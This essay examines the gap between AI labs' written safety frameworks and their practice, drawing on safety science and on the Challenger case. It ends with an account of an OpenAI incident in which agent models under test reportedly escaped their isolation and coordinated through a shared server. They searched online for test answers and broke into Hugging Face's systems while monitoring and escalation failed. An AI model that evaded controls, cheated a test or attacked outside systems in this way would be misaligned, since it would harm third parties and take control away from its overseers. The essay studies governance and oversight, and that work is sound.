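# The gap between written safety procedures and actual decision-making inside AI labs

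## What do "work as imagined" and "work as done" mean?

At two Australian teaching hospitals with electronic medication records, the rules required a nurse to wheel a computer to the bedside, open one patient's record, check who the patient was, give the medicine and sign for it immediately. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, observed nurses there across 91 shifts and saw some depart from these rules. Nurses prepared medicines for several patients at once and told the cups apart by bed numbers written on scraps of paper. Some signed for a dose before giving it, while others gave a dose before the system would accept the entry and signed later, but the record would show a dose and a signature in both cases.

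In safety science, "work as imagined" is what the people who write or read procedures believe happens or should happen. "Work as done" is what workers actually do.

The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable models, known as labs, now publish their own safety procedures. These documents, called safety frameworks, state which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for, what safeguards those capabilities require and who decides. Labs make their own release decisions, and a bad one could hurt people who had no part in it, so outsiders want to check that labs follow their frameworks.

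### Where the terms come from

The idea is older than the English terms. In 1955 Ombredane, a neuropsychologist, and Faverge, a statistician, published *L'analyse du travail* after finding that the aptitude tests of the time did not match the demands of real jobs. An extract on the website For Work / Against Work quotes Ombredane's instruction to study both "the What and the How", meaning what the task requires and how the worker does it. Ergonomists kept the distinction, and the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational health and safety, separates the task a firm prescribes from the task its workers carry out.

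Half a century later the idea entered resilience engineering, a branch of safety research on how organisations cope with changing conditions. In 2006, Sidney Dekker described its part in the field's early discussions, and Erik Hollnagel made it widely known. Later writers sometimes credit Hollnagel with inventing it, though he credits the French in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (2017).

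Hollnagel's argument for distinguishing the two starts with working conditions. Anyone writing a procedure has to assume a setting for it, such as one with enough staff and working equipment, which Hollnagel calls the "World-as-Imagined". Chip factories and drug manufacturers can keep the real world close to it, at considerable cost, but most industries, including aviation, cannot. Distance makes the mismatch worse. People who plan their own morning soon notice when the plan has slipped and change either the plan or the work, but people who write procedures for others to use elsewhere and later get little of that correction.

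People other than procedure writers also rely on an imagined version of the work. Steven Shorrock's 2017 editorial in HindSight, a magazine on air traffic safety, listed auditors, regulators, lawyers and senior managers among those who imagine an air traffic controller's work from outside the operations room.

### What a reviewer gets to see

Shorrock and Williams added two more terms, work as prescribed and work as disclosed. Petersson, Määttä and colleagues (2026) set out all four in *Exploring how patient involvement is enacted in the Swedish national system*. Work as prescribed is work as formally defined in laws, policies, checklists and job descriptions. Work as disclosed is what people say or write about their work when someone else will see it.

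An outside reviewer mostly sees work as disclosed, which includes interviews and the forms and logs that workers fill in knowing a supervisor may read them. *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* (Shorrock, 2020) gives several reasons why such accounts differ from the work itself. The speaker may not know the work well, may find the technical detail hard to convey, or may fear the consequences of speaking openly.

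A surgeon's anecdote in HindSight's *More Views from Elsewhere* (2017) shows the last of these. A laser protection supervisor at a distant site writes the safety policy for an operating theatre without knowing how the theatre works. Where the policy is impractical, the local team works around it. When the supervisor visits, the team assures them that everyone follows the rules to the letter.

Debono and colleagues found the same thing on hospital wards, where some nurses denied using workarounds that the researchers had routinely observed. The nurses were not necessarily lying, since nurses who solve problems all day may not think of a solution as a workaround or as worth mentioning.

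Observing work directly helps, but it is hard to arrange. Petersson and colleagues studied how Swedish health bodies involved patients in national planning. They read five documents, interviewed nine people and asked seven working groups for permission to observe. Two groups agreed, and by prior arrangement the researchers began observing only after each group had spent an hour on internal work. The documents mostly showed work as imagined and the interviews work as disclosed. The few examples of work as done all came from the two meetings.

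### How a gap forms

Scott Snook, a US Army officer, coined the term "practical drift", which he defined in *Friendly Fire* as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He studied an incident in April 1994 in which two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. There were rules to prevent this. The Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster* reported at the time that pilots of friendly aircraft were supposed to meet the day before to discuss their missions, had four means of radio communication, and could fall back on identifying one another by sight. Investigators spent almost two years on the case without identifying a culprit.

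Drift happens as each unit adjusts the written rule for local convenience. On ordinary days the adjusted practice works as well as the rule or better, and newcomers learn the practice. But each unit still assumes that the others follow the written rule, and that assumption fails on the rare day when they have to act together. The early part of this process was present on the Australian wards, where a nurse from the casual pool explained that on each ward "you play by their rules". *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, examines the same shootdown with a model that looks for inadequate control over safety at every level of an organisation. Under that model, drift among pilots and controllers is only part of the explanation, which must also cover why nobody above them corrected it.

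The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, in which people largely followed the procedure but the standard itself had changed. The shuttle exploded 73 seconds into its flight, with seven people aboard. The case is an example of normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because earlier departures caused no visible harm.

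Primary and backup rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. The design did not allow for the gas to erode the rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares the loss of Columbia with that of Challenger, describes how NASA responded when erosion appeared anyway. Engineers analysed the first damaged ring, concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, and let the shuttle fly. That decision became a precedent. When erosion recurred, they took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. Every worse case widened the range of damage that counted as normal, which the Board likened to "an elastic waistband".

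In *System Effects*, Vaughan points to the order in which the evidence arrived to explain why nobody was alarmed. After a ring was damaged, later flights would show little or no damage, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Later, erosion became so frequent that it seemed routine, while the alarming cases seemed like anomalies. In January 1985, a shuttle flew after three nights of unprecedented cold, and gas ate through to the backup ring and blackened the putty in between. The joint had nearly failed, but engineers reasoned that the backup was undamaged and that Florida was unlikely to see such cold again. Slides from NASA (2021) include their conclusion, "not desirable, but is acceptable". By then, NASA habitually lowered its estimate of the problem, and in the month before Challenger's launch it closed the joint out of its problem-reporting system.

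On the evening of 27 January 1986, the forecast was for 22°F (−5.5°C). According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, 34 people in three locations discussed the forecast in a telephone conference. Engineers warned of the cold but could not persuade the managers without test data on how it affected O-ring erosion. They had no such data because collecting it had remained a low priority after the 1985 flight.

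All this happened under a formal review, the four-tier Flight Readiness Review that NASA held before each launch. Vaughan describes it as adversarial and open to all. The people at the top depended on the project groups below for engineering information, so they ratified what those groups sent up. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" to mean that the way information travelled obscured how serious the O-ring problem was, even though nobody hid it. Staff believed they had done everything they could for safety because they had followed all the rules.

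The presidential commission that investigated Challenger took a harsher view, blaming a flawed decision process and the managers who ran it. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that NASA had made a disastrous mistake and that misconduct did not explain it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board sided with Vaughan on this point, because a person playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, whereas each launch decision had seemed correct when considered alone. That seems right for most of the period, but it fits the last months less well, when, as the Board also noted, not all the engineers agreed.

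Drift and normalization both start from a rule that people once meant to follow. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) describes decoupling, in which an organisation keeps formal rules for outside approval while its daily work runs separately from them. In such an organisation, the rule may never have governed the work.

They argue that courts, professions and public opinion come to treat certain things, such as a safety department or a No Smoking sign, as marks of a responsible organisation. Organisations that adopt them gain legitimacy, and with it support and resources, while those that don't risk charges of negligence, whether or not the measures do any good. But the rules are too general to fit the particulars of the work. Enforcing them strictly would cause conflict, and close inspection would put the mismatch on public record. So managers let people sort out the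 work informally, inspection becomes light or ceremonial, and everybody, often including accrediting agencies and boards of trustees, assumes that everybody else is acting in good faith.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders find the output hard to judge, and their examples included research and development units. They did not call decoupling fraud, and they took no position on whether organisations that do it perform worse overall. Their argument is a reason to ask whether AI labs' written procedures differ from their practice, but it is not evidence either way.

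A doctor wrote in HindSight that their organisation had 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines, and that people, including the authors, had opened nearly 19% of them fewer than five times. Staff often wrote such documents to satisfy external agencies. After an incident, someone could still say, "yes, we had a policy for that".

Reviewers need a different method to check for each of these explanations. Practical drift leaves the written rule unchanged, so they have to watch the work. Normalization of deviance can leave complete and accurate records, and reviewers find it by comparing the current standard with the original one. To detect decoupling, it helps to ask who last opened the policy and what they did differently as a result.

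### Whether a gap is a fault

Managers have traditionally assumed that the plan is right and that workers who depart from it do the job less effectively. Hollnagel traces this attitude to the scientific management of the early twentieth century. A modern version is the Zero Accident Vision, whose supporters believe that all accidents are preventable and want "simple and non-negotiable standards". Debono and colleagues found a similar tendency in the literature on hospitals, where organisations treated a departure from policy as risky in itself.

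A better argument for this view than habit is that workers deal with the inconvenience of a safety rule every day but may never see the accident it prevents, so their experience will tend to make them undervalue it. The shuttle, for example, had flown 24 times without a failure before Challenger.

Hollnagel and others who favour what they call Safety-II, the study of why work usually goes right, reply that no procedure covers every situation and that people keep work safe by adjusting. On the wards, for example, a nurse who obeyed the rule when a prescription had expired and no doctor was available might leave a patient without a needed drug. Nurses also left the computer outside isolation rooms to avoid carrying resistant bacteria from bed to bed. An anaesthetist in HindSight described emergency surgery for a burst aorta, where the team skips steps in procedures designed for planned operations.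 Investigators may reprimand the team for this if the patient does badly, but often nobody notes the departure if the patient does well, so the organisation learns about adaptation mainly from cases that end badly.

Nurses knew that their adaptation carried a risk. Leaving the computer at the door made infection less likely but made giving the wrong medicine more likely, so they added extra checks of their own.

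Hollnagel aims to understand what shapes the work and keep its variation "within acceptable limits", not to defend every departure from procedure. But NASA's engineers also thought they were within acceptable limits. The cases probably differ in how quickly people get feedback. A surgical team soon finds out whether a shortcut hurt the patient. People guarding against a rare catastrophe may see a practice appear to work for years before it fails, so their confidence in it should count for less.

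### Telling the cases apart

A reviewer who finds a difference between procedure and practice therefore needs to identify which of the four kinds it is, rather than just call it "a gap". The wards that Debono and colleagues studied had examples of all four.

| Kind of case | What marks it | Example from the wards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless adaptation | People carry out a step differently and still secure what the step protects | A colleague reads the record aloud from the doorway while a nurse gives medicines in an isolation room |
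| Permitted discretion | The procedure leaves the choice to the person who made it | A nurse withholds a medicine and enters a reason, as the system allows |
| Breach of procedure | Someone omits a required protection, or takes a decision that belongs to somebody else | One nurse goes alone to the bedside with a medicine that requires two |
| Misleading record | A reader would come away believing something false about what happened | Both nurses sign that they have given a medicine while it is still in preparation |

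Work can depart from a procedure or design even when the outcome is good. A nurse who acts alone has breached the procedure even if the patient gets the right drug, and an O-ring that eroded but held was still operating outside its design.

A misleading record can accompany any of the other three, which concern the work itself rather than the account of it. Another contributor to HindSight reported that surgeons in sterile gloves cannot sign X-ray request forms, so the anaesthetist often signs instead. The patient gets the same X-ray, but someone auditing the forms would misidentify who requested it. In this case, the radiology managers refused to believe that their own staff allowed the practice.

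The Challenger approvals are hard to classify this way. People with the authority to accept the risk did so in the proper meeting, and the paperwork recorded it. Most of those decisions, taken individually, would pass as permitted discretion. The problem appears only when someone compares the last decision with the standard that applied before the first.

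## How do AI labs' written procedures say safety decisions are made?

Whether a decision at a lab is a breach or permitted discretion depends on what the procedure lets each person decide. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish frameworks detailed enough to show how a model is supposed to move from its first tests to its release. Under both frameworks, the chief executive normally makes the final decision, though at Anthropic one other officer shares it.

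### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI was still measuring a new model against these thresholds in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026.

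OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, and it promised to halt further development until it had specified them. It expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

Under OpenAI's written procedure, staff run automated tests on a new model before its release. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a dangerous capability. Staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. The scores alone do not settle the decision, because the group also uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence",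 including evidence about how sound the tests were.

A model that crosses a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which describes how the planned release could lead to severe harm, which protections cover each route to harm, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but warns that they are not "a definitive checklist". It sets no general figure for acceptable remaining risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions. OpenAI wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

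This process produces only a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The chief executive could therefore approve a release against the group's advice without breaching the framework.

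The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees leadership. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". Testifying in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also recalled other occasions when the committee asked for more data before a final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised OpenAI's corporate restructuring, quotes this testimony.

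OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. For major releases, it also promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where necessary. But the framework does not require OpenAI to disclose whether leadership followed the group's recommendation, so the published reasons could omit a disagreement between leadership and the group.

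### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a web page updated on 2 December. A single model is harder to follow under this policy because Anthropic built it around a periodic Risk Report instead of around each release. The company publishes the report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and some that it uses only internally.

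If Anthropic releases a model between two of these reports and considers it "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis at release. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy, approves "relevant" development and release decisions.

The next Risk Report then covers the model. Internal specialists assess the risks and write a draft. Anthropic asks other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders, to look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any development or release plans that follow from it. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the two.

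Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when "marginal risk" plays "a major role" in the case for going ahead. The marginal-risk argument is that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The policy does not specify who decides whether the role is major, but it would probably be the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Unlike OpenAI's policy, Anthropic's does not say that the board can reverse a decision, although a board ordinarily has authority over a chief executive.

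Anthropic commits to writing down more than OpenAI does. Each Risk Report must cover the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must acknowledge every redaction in the public version and give the complete version to at least 200 employees. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how the company reviews models before internal use and another on Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

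Each report must also describe noteworthy cases in which Anthropic's safeguards differed from what the previous report said. If Anthropic keeps this promise, it will record part of the gap between its documents and its practice, although it decides which differences are noteworthy.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report in two situations. One is when the Trust asks for it. The other is when the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions.

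### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The 2025 versions of three other large developers' frameworks gave outsiders less information about how decisions are made. Google DeepMind required a corporate governance body to approve a safety case before the general release of any model with a listed dangerous capability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company named several internal councils as examples of such bodies but did not say which would decide. Meta left the decision to senior decision-makers but did not specify their positions. xAI relied more on numerical thresholds. For example, it would accept a model that lied in fewer than half the cases on one honesty test. It also assigned each risk an internal "owner".

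A numerical limit is easier to check than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize", but it helps only if the number is sensible. xAI's limit, for example, would allow a model that lies in 45% of test cases.

### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, turned established risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria. They scored every company on every criterion, with quotations and reasons for each score.

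Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the overall median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The median was 16% for identifying risks, 17% for analysing them, 21% for treating them and 20% for governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision.

Governance also had the most room for easy improvement, since a company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so, the immaturity of the science does little to excuse weak governance.

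Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final say or a veto. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. Three companies (G42, Cohere and Microsoft) mentioned a similar role, and the other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero on that criterion. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

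These scores measure what companies promise, not what they do. A careless company might score well by writing an excellent framework that it then ignores, while a careful company might score poorly because it writes very little down. The scores also depend partly on the researchers' judgment, and Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite of its framework.

The study is more useful for showing how little a reviewer could check. Stelling and colleagues found that when commitments were vague, it was hard to determine whether a company had kept them. A company that promises only to "consider" a pause can hardly break that promise, so a reviewer who counts breaches will find few at the companies with the weakest commitments.

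### When the document changes

A lab whose practice departs from its rules can change the rules to match. Anthropic's online history of its policy includes an early, minor example (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024, the company reviewed its first year under the policy and found several departures. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area had not been designed to show the safety margin the policy required.

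Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance. In the next version of the policy, it extended the deadline to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse, and replaced the fixed safety margin with a looser requirement. Anthropic disclosed all of this, and its reasons are plausible. But someone who compared its later practice only with the later rules would not have known that the rules had changed.

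Anthropic (2026) announced a much larger change on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0. Until then, the company had committed not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new version split that commitment into things Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

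Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If a cautious lab stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the cautious lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all competitors at that level of capability have strong safety measures, it will delay until it can match those measures. Both conditions depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often have too little information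 to be sure.

There is a reasonable case for the new version. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that Risk Reports let Anthropic signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. A company that had promised to stop in that situation would be tempted to understate the risk. But Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that companies that measure their risk against competitors' could all lower their standards together.

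Either way, the change affects what outsiders can check. Before February, training a dangerous model without adequate safeguards would have been a breach. Anthropic may now do this if it explains the decision and, where marginal risk is a large part of the explanation, gets approval from the board and the Trust.

OpenAI had also loosened its limits. According to Fortune (2025), it had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the April 2025 framework, it may lower its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the rival's release, announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise. Safety experts disagreed about the revision, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it at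 all.

A lab's practice can also be stricter than its written policy. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he listed the company's steps as voluntary actions. The policy allows for such steps, since Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where nothing obliges it to. But because the pause is voluntary, the chief executive can also choose to end it.

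OpenAI's announcements have similarly moved faster than its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new monitoring and security requirements for training and promised to revise the framework to include such safeguards. A month later, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required to continue certain frontier training runs, but OpenAI was still writing the rules for it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers safeguards from research to public release. A reviewer who read only the framework would miss much of this.

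### Which documents the law covers

Until recently these frameworks were voluntary. Four sets of rules now either require large developers to have one or give them a legal reason to.

| Rules | Dates | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; the duties it supports began to apply in August 2025 | Supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, if they sign the code as a way of showing that they comply with the AI Act |
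| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Meet similar duties, with independent audits from 2028 |

The framework that a company files under these laws may not be its best-known one. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under California law and as the public summary of its European one. OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in separate documents.

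OpenAI's legal document is stricter than its voluntary one in some ways. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the voluntary document's threshold of thousands of deaths. It also commits OpenAI to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. But it refers readers to the voluntary Preparedness Framework for more detail on who makes release decisions, so it is uncertain whether skipping a step in that framework would break the law. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation under SB 53 is also unclear.

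### Who carries out the written duties

A written procedure can name who makes a decision without identifying who does the work behind it. When OpenAI introduced its first framework in December 2023, it formed a Preparedness team as well as the Safety Advisory Group, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. The 2025 version gives duties to the advisory group and to leadership but does not identify the team that runs the tests. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution.

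In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Constantin (2026) repeated this in *OpenAI preparedness team*, published on the news site The Next Web, and added that no single team now had a full view of the risks.

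An OpenAI spokesperson told the site, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin published the denial the next day and acknowledged that the site should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

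Neither side disputed that different people led the work on different risks, but they disagreed about whether those people still formed a team. That matters because a model's abilities can combine. For example, OpenAI's framework warns that a model that is highly skilled at hacking and can act alone for long periods might defeat the safeguards against every other risk.

Outsiders had little evidence to settle the question. OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work, and some of the people who had led it were leaving. CTech, drawing on the Financial Times, listed Johannes Heidecke, the head of systems safety, among the recent departures. The legal framework OpenAI published in May gives a Head of Preparedness the right to propose changes to it, but the company's statement, as Constantin quoted it, did not mention anyone in that post. The Preparedness Framework also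 didn't settle the question, because OpenAI could comply with it under either arrangement as long as the required reports reached the advisory group.

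## What happened at OpenAI when events ran ahead of the written rules?

In July 2026, the month OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, models that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents, so they could take a long series of actions on a computer without a person directing each one. The test, called ExploitGym, measured how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. It had also tried to isolate the models from the internet, but they got online and searched for the answers to the test.

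Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of what the public knows about how OpenAI's staff handled the episode comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in late August. The report contains what OpenAI chose to disclose, and its likely readers included state officials. Axios noted that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI earlier that week and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents. Still, much of the account is unflattering to OpenAI, which is some reason to believe it.

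### Eight weeks of signals

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software server to exchange messages with other agents. The team also saw internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. In its timeline, OpenAI did not name the team, describe its reaction or mention whether it told anyone else.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a run of ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

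Agents had gained administrator-level control of the server the day before, but responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded the server and caused an outage. This time they opened a security incident. They took the server offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. Within about a day they had a rebuilt server running with the known weaknesses blocked, and on 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to the company that makes the software.

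When OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. The internal team had seen the board about six weeks earlier, and the on-call responders ten days earlier.

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

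On 19 July, another alert reported unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems. Responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack it had announced, so the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

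Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure set off the 19 July alert, and according to OpenAI, that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might have made the connection later without the alert, since Hugging Face was also investigating and had found the address of OpenAI's server in its evidence. But no OpenAI monitor had flagged the Hugging Face break-in during the three days it lasted.

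Shutting the models down also took more than one attempt. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. On 29 July, OpenAI found one more version from that family still receiving a little traffic and shut it down too.

### The plan that already existed

OpenAI had a written plan for this kind of event. The Frontier Governance Framework it published in May describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan for assessing whether an event is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams then investigate the cause and, if necessary, contain the incident. Staff write a retrospective "if needed". OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents.

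The plan in the framework starts with detection, including through automated monitoring and employee reports. Employees picked something up in May, and monitoring did in June and July, all before the break-in. The failure seems to have come at the next step, when somebody had to decide what kind of event this was and who should be told.

The response on 5 July shows how much that decision mattered. Responders treated the event as a security problem with a vulnerable server, and they handled that problem quickly and competently. But there was also a problem of alignment, which is whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. The models had learned to work together to get around the limits on them, and rebuilding a server did not change that. Restarting the tests on 7 July would have made sense if the server had been the whole problem.

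OpenAI wrote that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly" into the usual categories of safety or security incident. That is fair, but the framework already had a loss-of-control category that looks close. OpenAI's description of it included "evading the controls of a model developer or user", which on a plain reading covers agents that get onto the internet from a test meant to be sealed.

A person on call might not have made the link, because a hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, and a network scan could pass for a model doing its job. The staff seem to have lacked instructions on when to treat such activity as an incident rather than an expected result.

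OpenAI ran an automated reviewer on its commercial products but not on these tests. When OpenAI later applied the reviewer to some of the records from the incident, it found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the decision of 27 June breached the plan, because the framework only summarises the plan and does not identify who may stop a test. OpenAI says that on-call staff "advised" against stopping that day, but it is unclear whether their advice was the decision or someone more senior made it. The staff broke the plan if it required them to refer the decision upwards, but if it let them decide, they were within their discretion and used it badly. OpenAI later promised to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, so the plan most likely did not specify who should decide. In that case, an auditor who checked the events of June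 against the plan might have found no breach.

Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy partly fits, since the people in charge lacked information that others in the organisation had, and there is no public evidence that anybody hid it. But NASA's managers knew the O-rings were eroding, whereas the May warning at OpenAI may never have entered a formal process.

### What the staff were thinking

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry closely, complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's technical report is "not the full report we need." He observed that it contains essentially no reasoning from OpenAI's employees, which he considered the most useful part.

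Mowshowitz also wrote that on several occasions, including in late May, a team saw the message board and decided not to interfere, halt work or pass the information up. This goes further than the published evidence. OpenAI's account shows that a team saw the activity and that, in early July, the relevant leaders did not know of it. The team might have decided to keep quiet, never thought of the activity as something to report, or told a manager who did nothing.

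Each of those possibilities calls for a different remedy. If the team thought the behaviour was harmless, OpenAI needs better definitions of what counts as dangerous. If the team reported it and a manager ignored the report, better definitions won't help much, because the failure was the manager's. If people hesitated because a halt would hold up research, the problem is incentives, and a clearer procedure might not fix it. The right remedy for 27 June also depends on why people acted as they did. It would help to know whether the on-call staff had heard about the events of May, whether they consulted anyone who works on alignment, and what they thought they would lose by stopping the test.

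OpenAI had partly anticipated the complaint. It said its report focused on technical lessons and that it was "separately continuing to review" how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing. It conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". There can be good reasons to withhold details of individual decisions, such as sparing junior staff from public blame. But the technical report gives only one sentence to the decision not to stop the test, while describing the agents' actions almost minute by minute in places.

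Two outside organisations, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and Redwood Research (which works on AI safety), also examined the incident. They were asked to assess how the models behaved. OpenAI (2026) said in its disclosure of the incident that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's own review. The committee's members may therefore have seen more about the staff's decisions than the public has.

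### What OpenAI changed

The technical report lists four additions to the incident response plan. Comparing them with OpenAI's May description gives a fair idea of what the plan lacked in the summer.

| Matter | Plan as described in May | Addition promised in August |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A procedure for judging how severe an event is | A list of model behaviours that require escalation, with a set response at each level |
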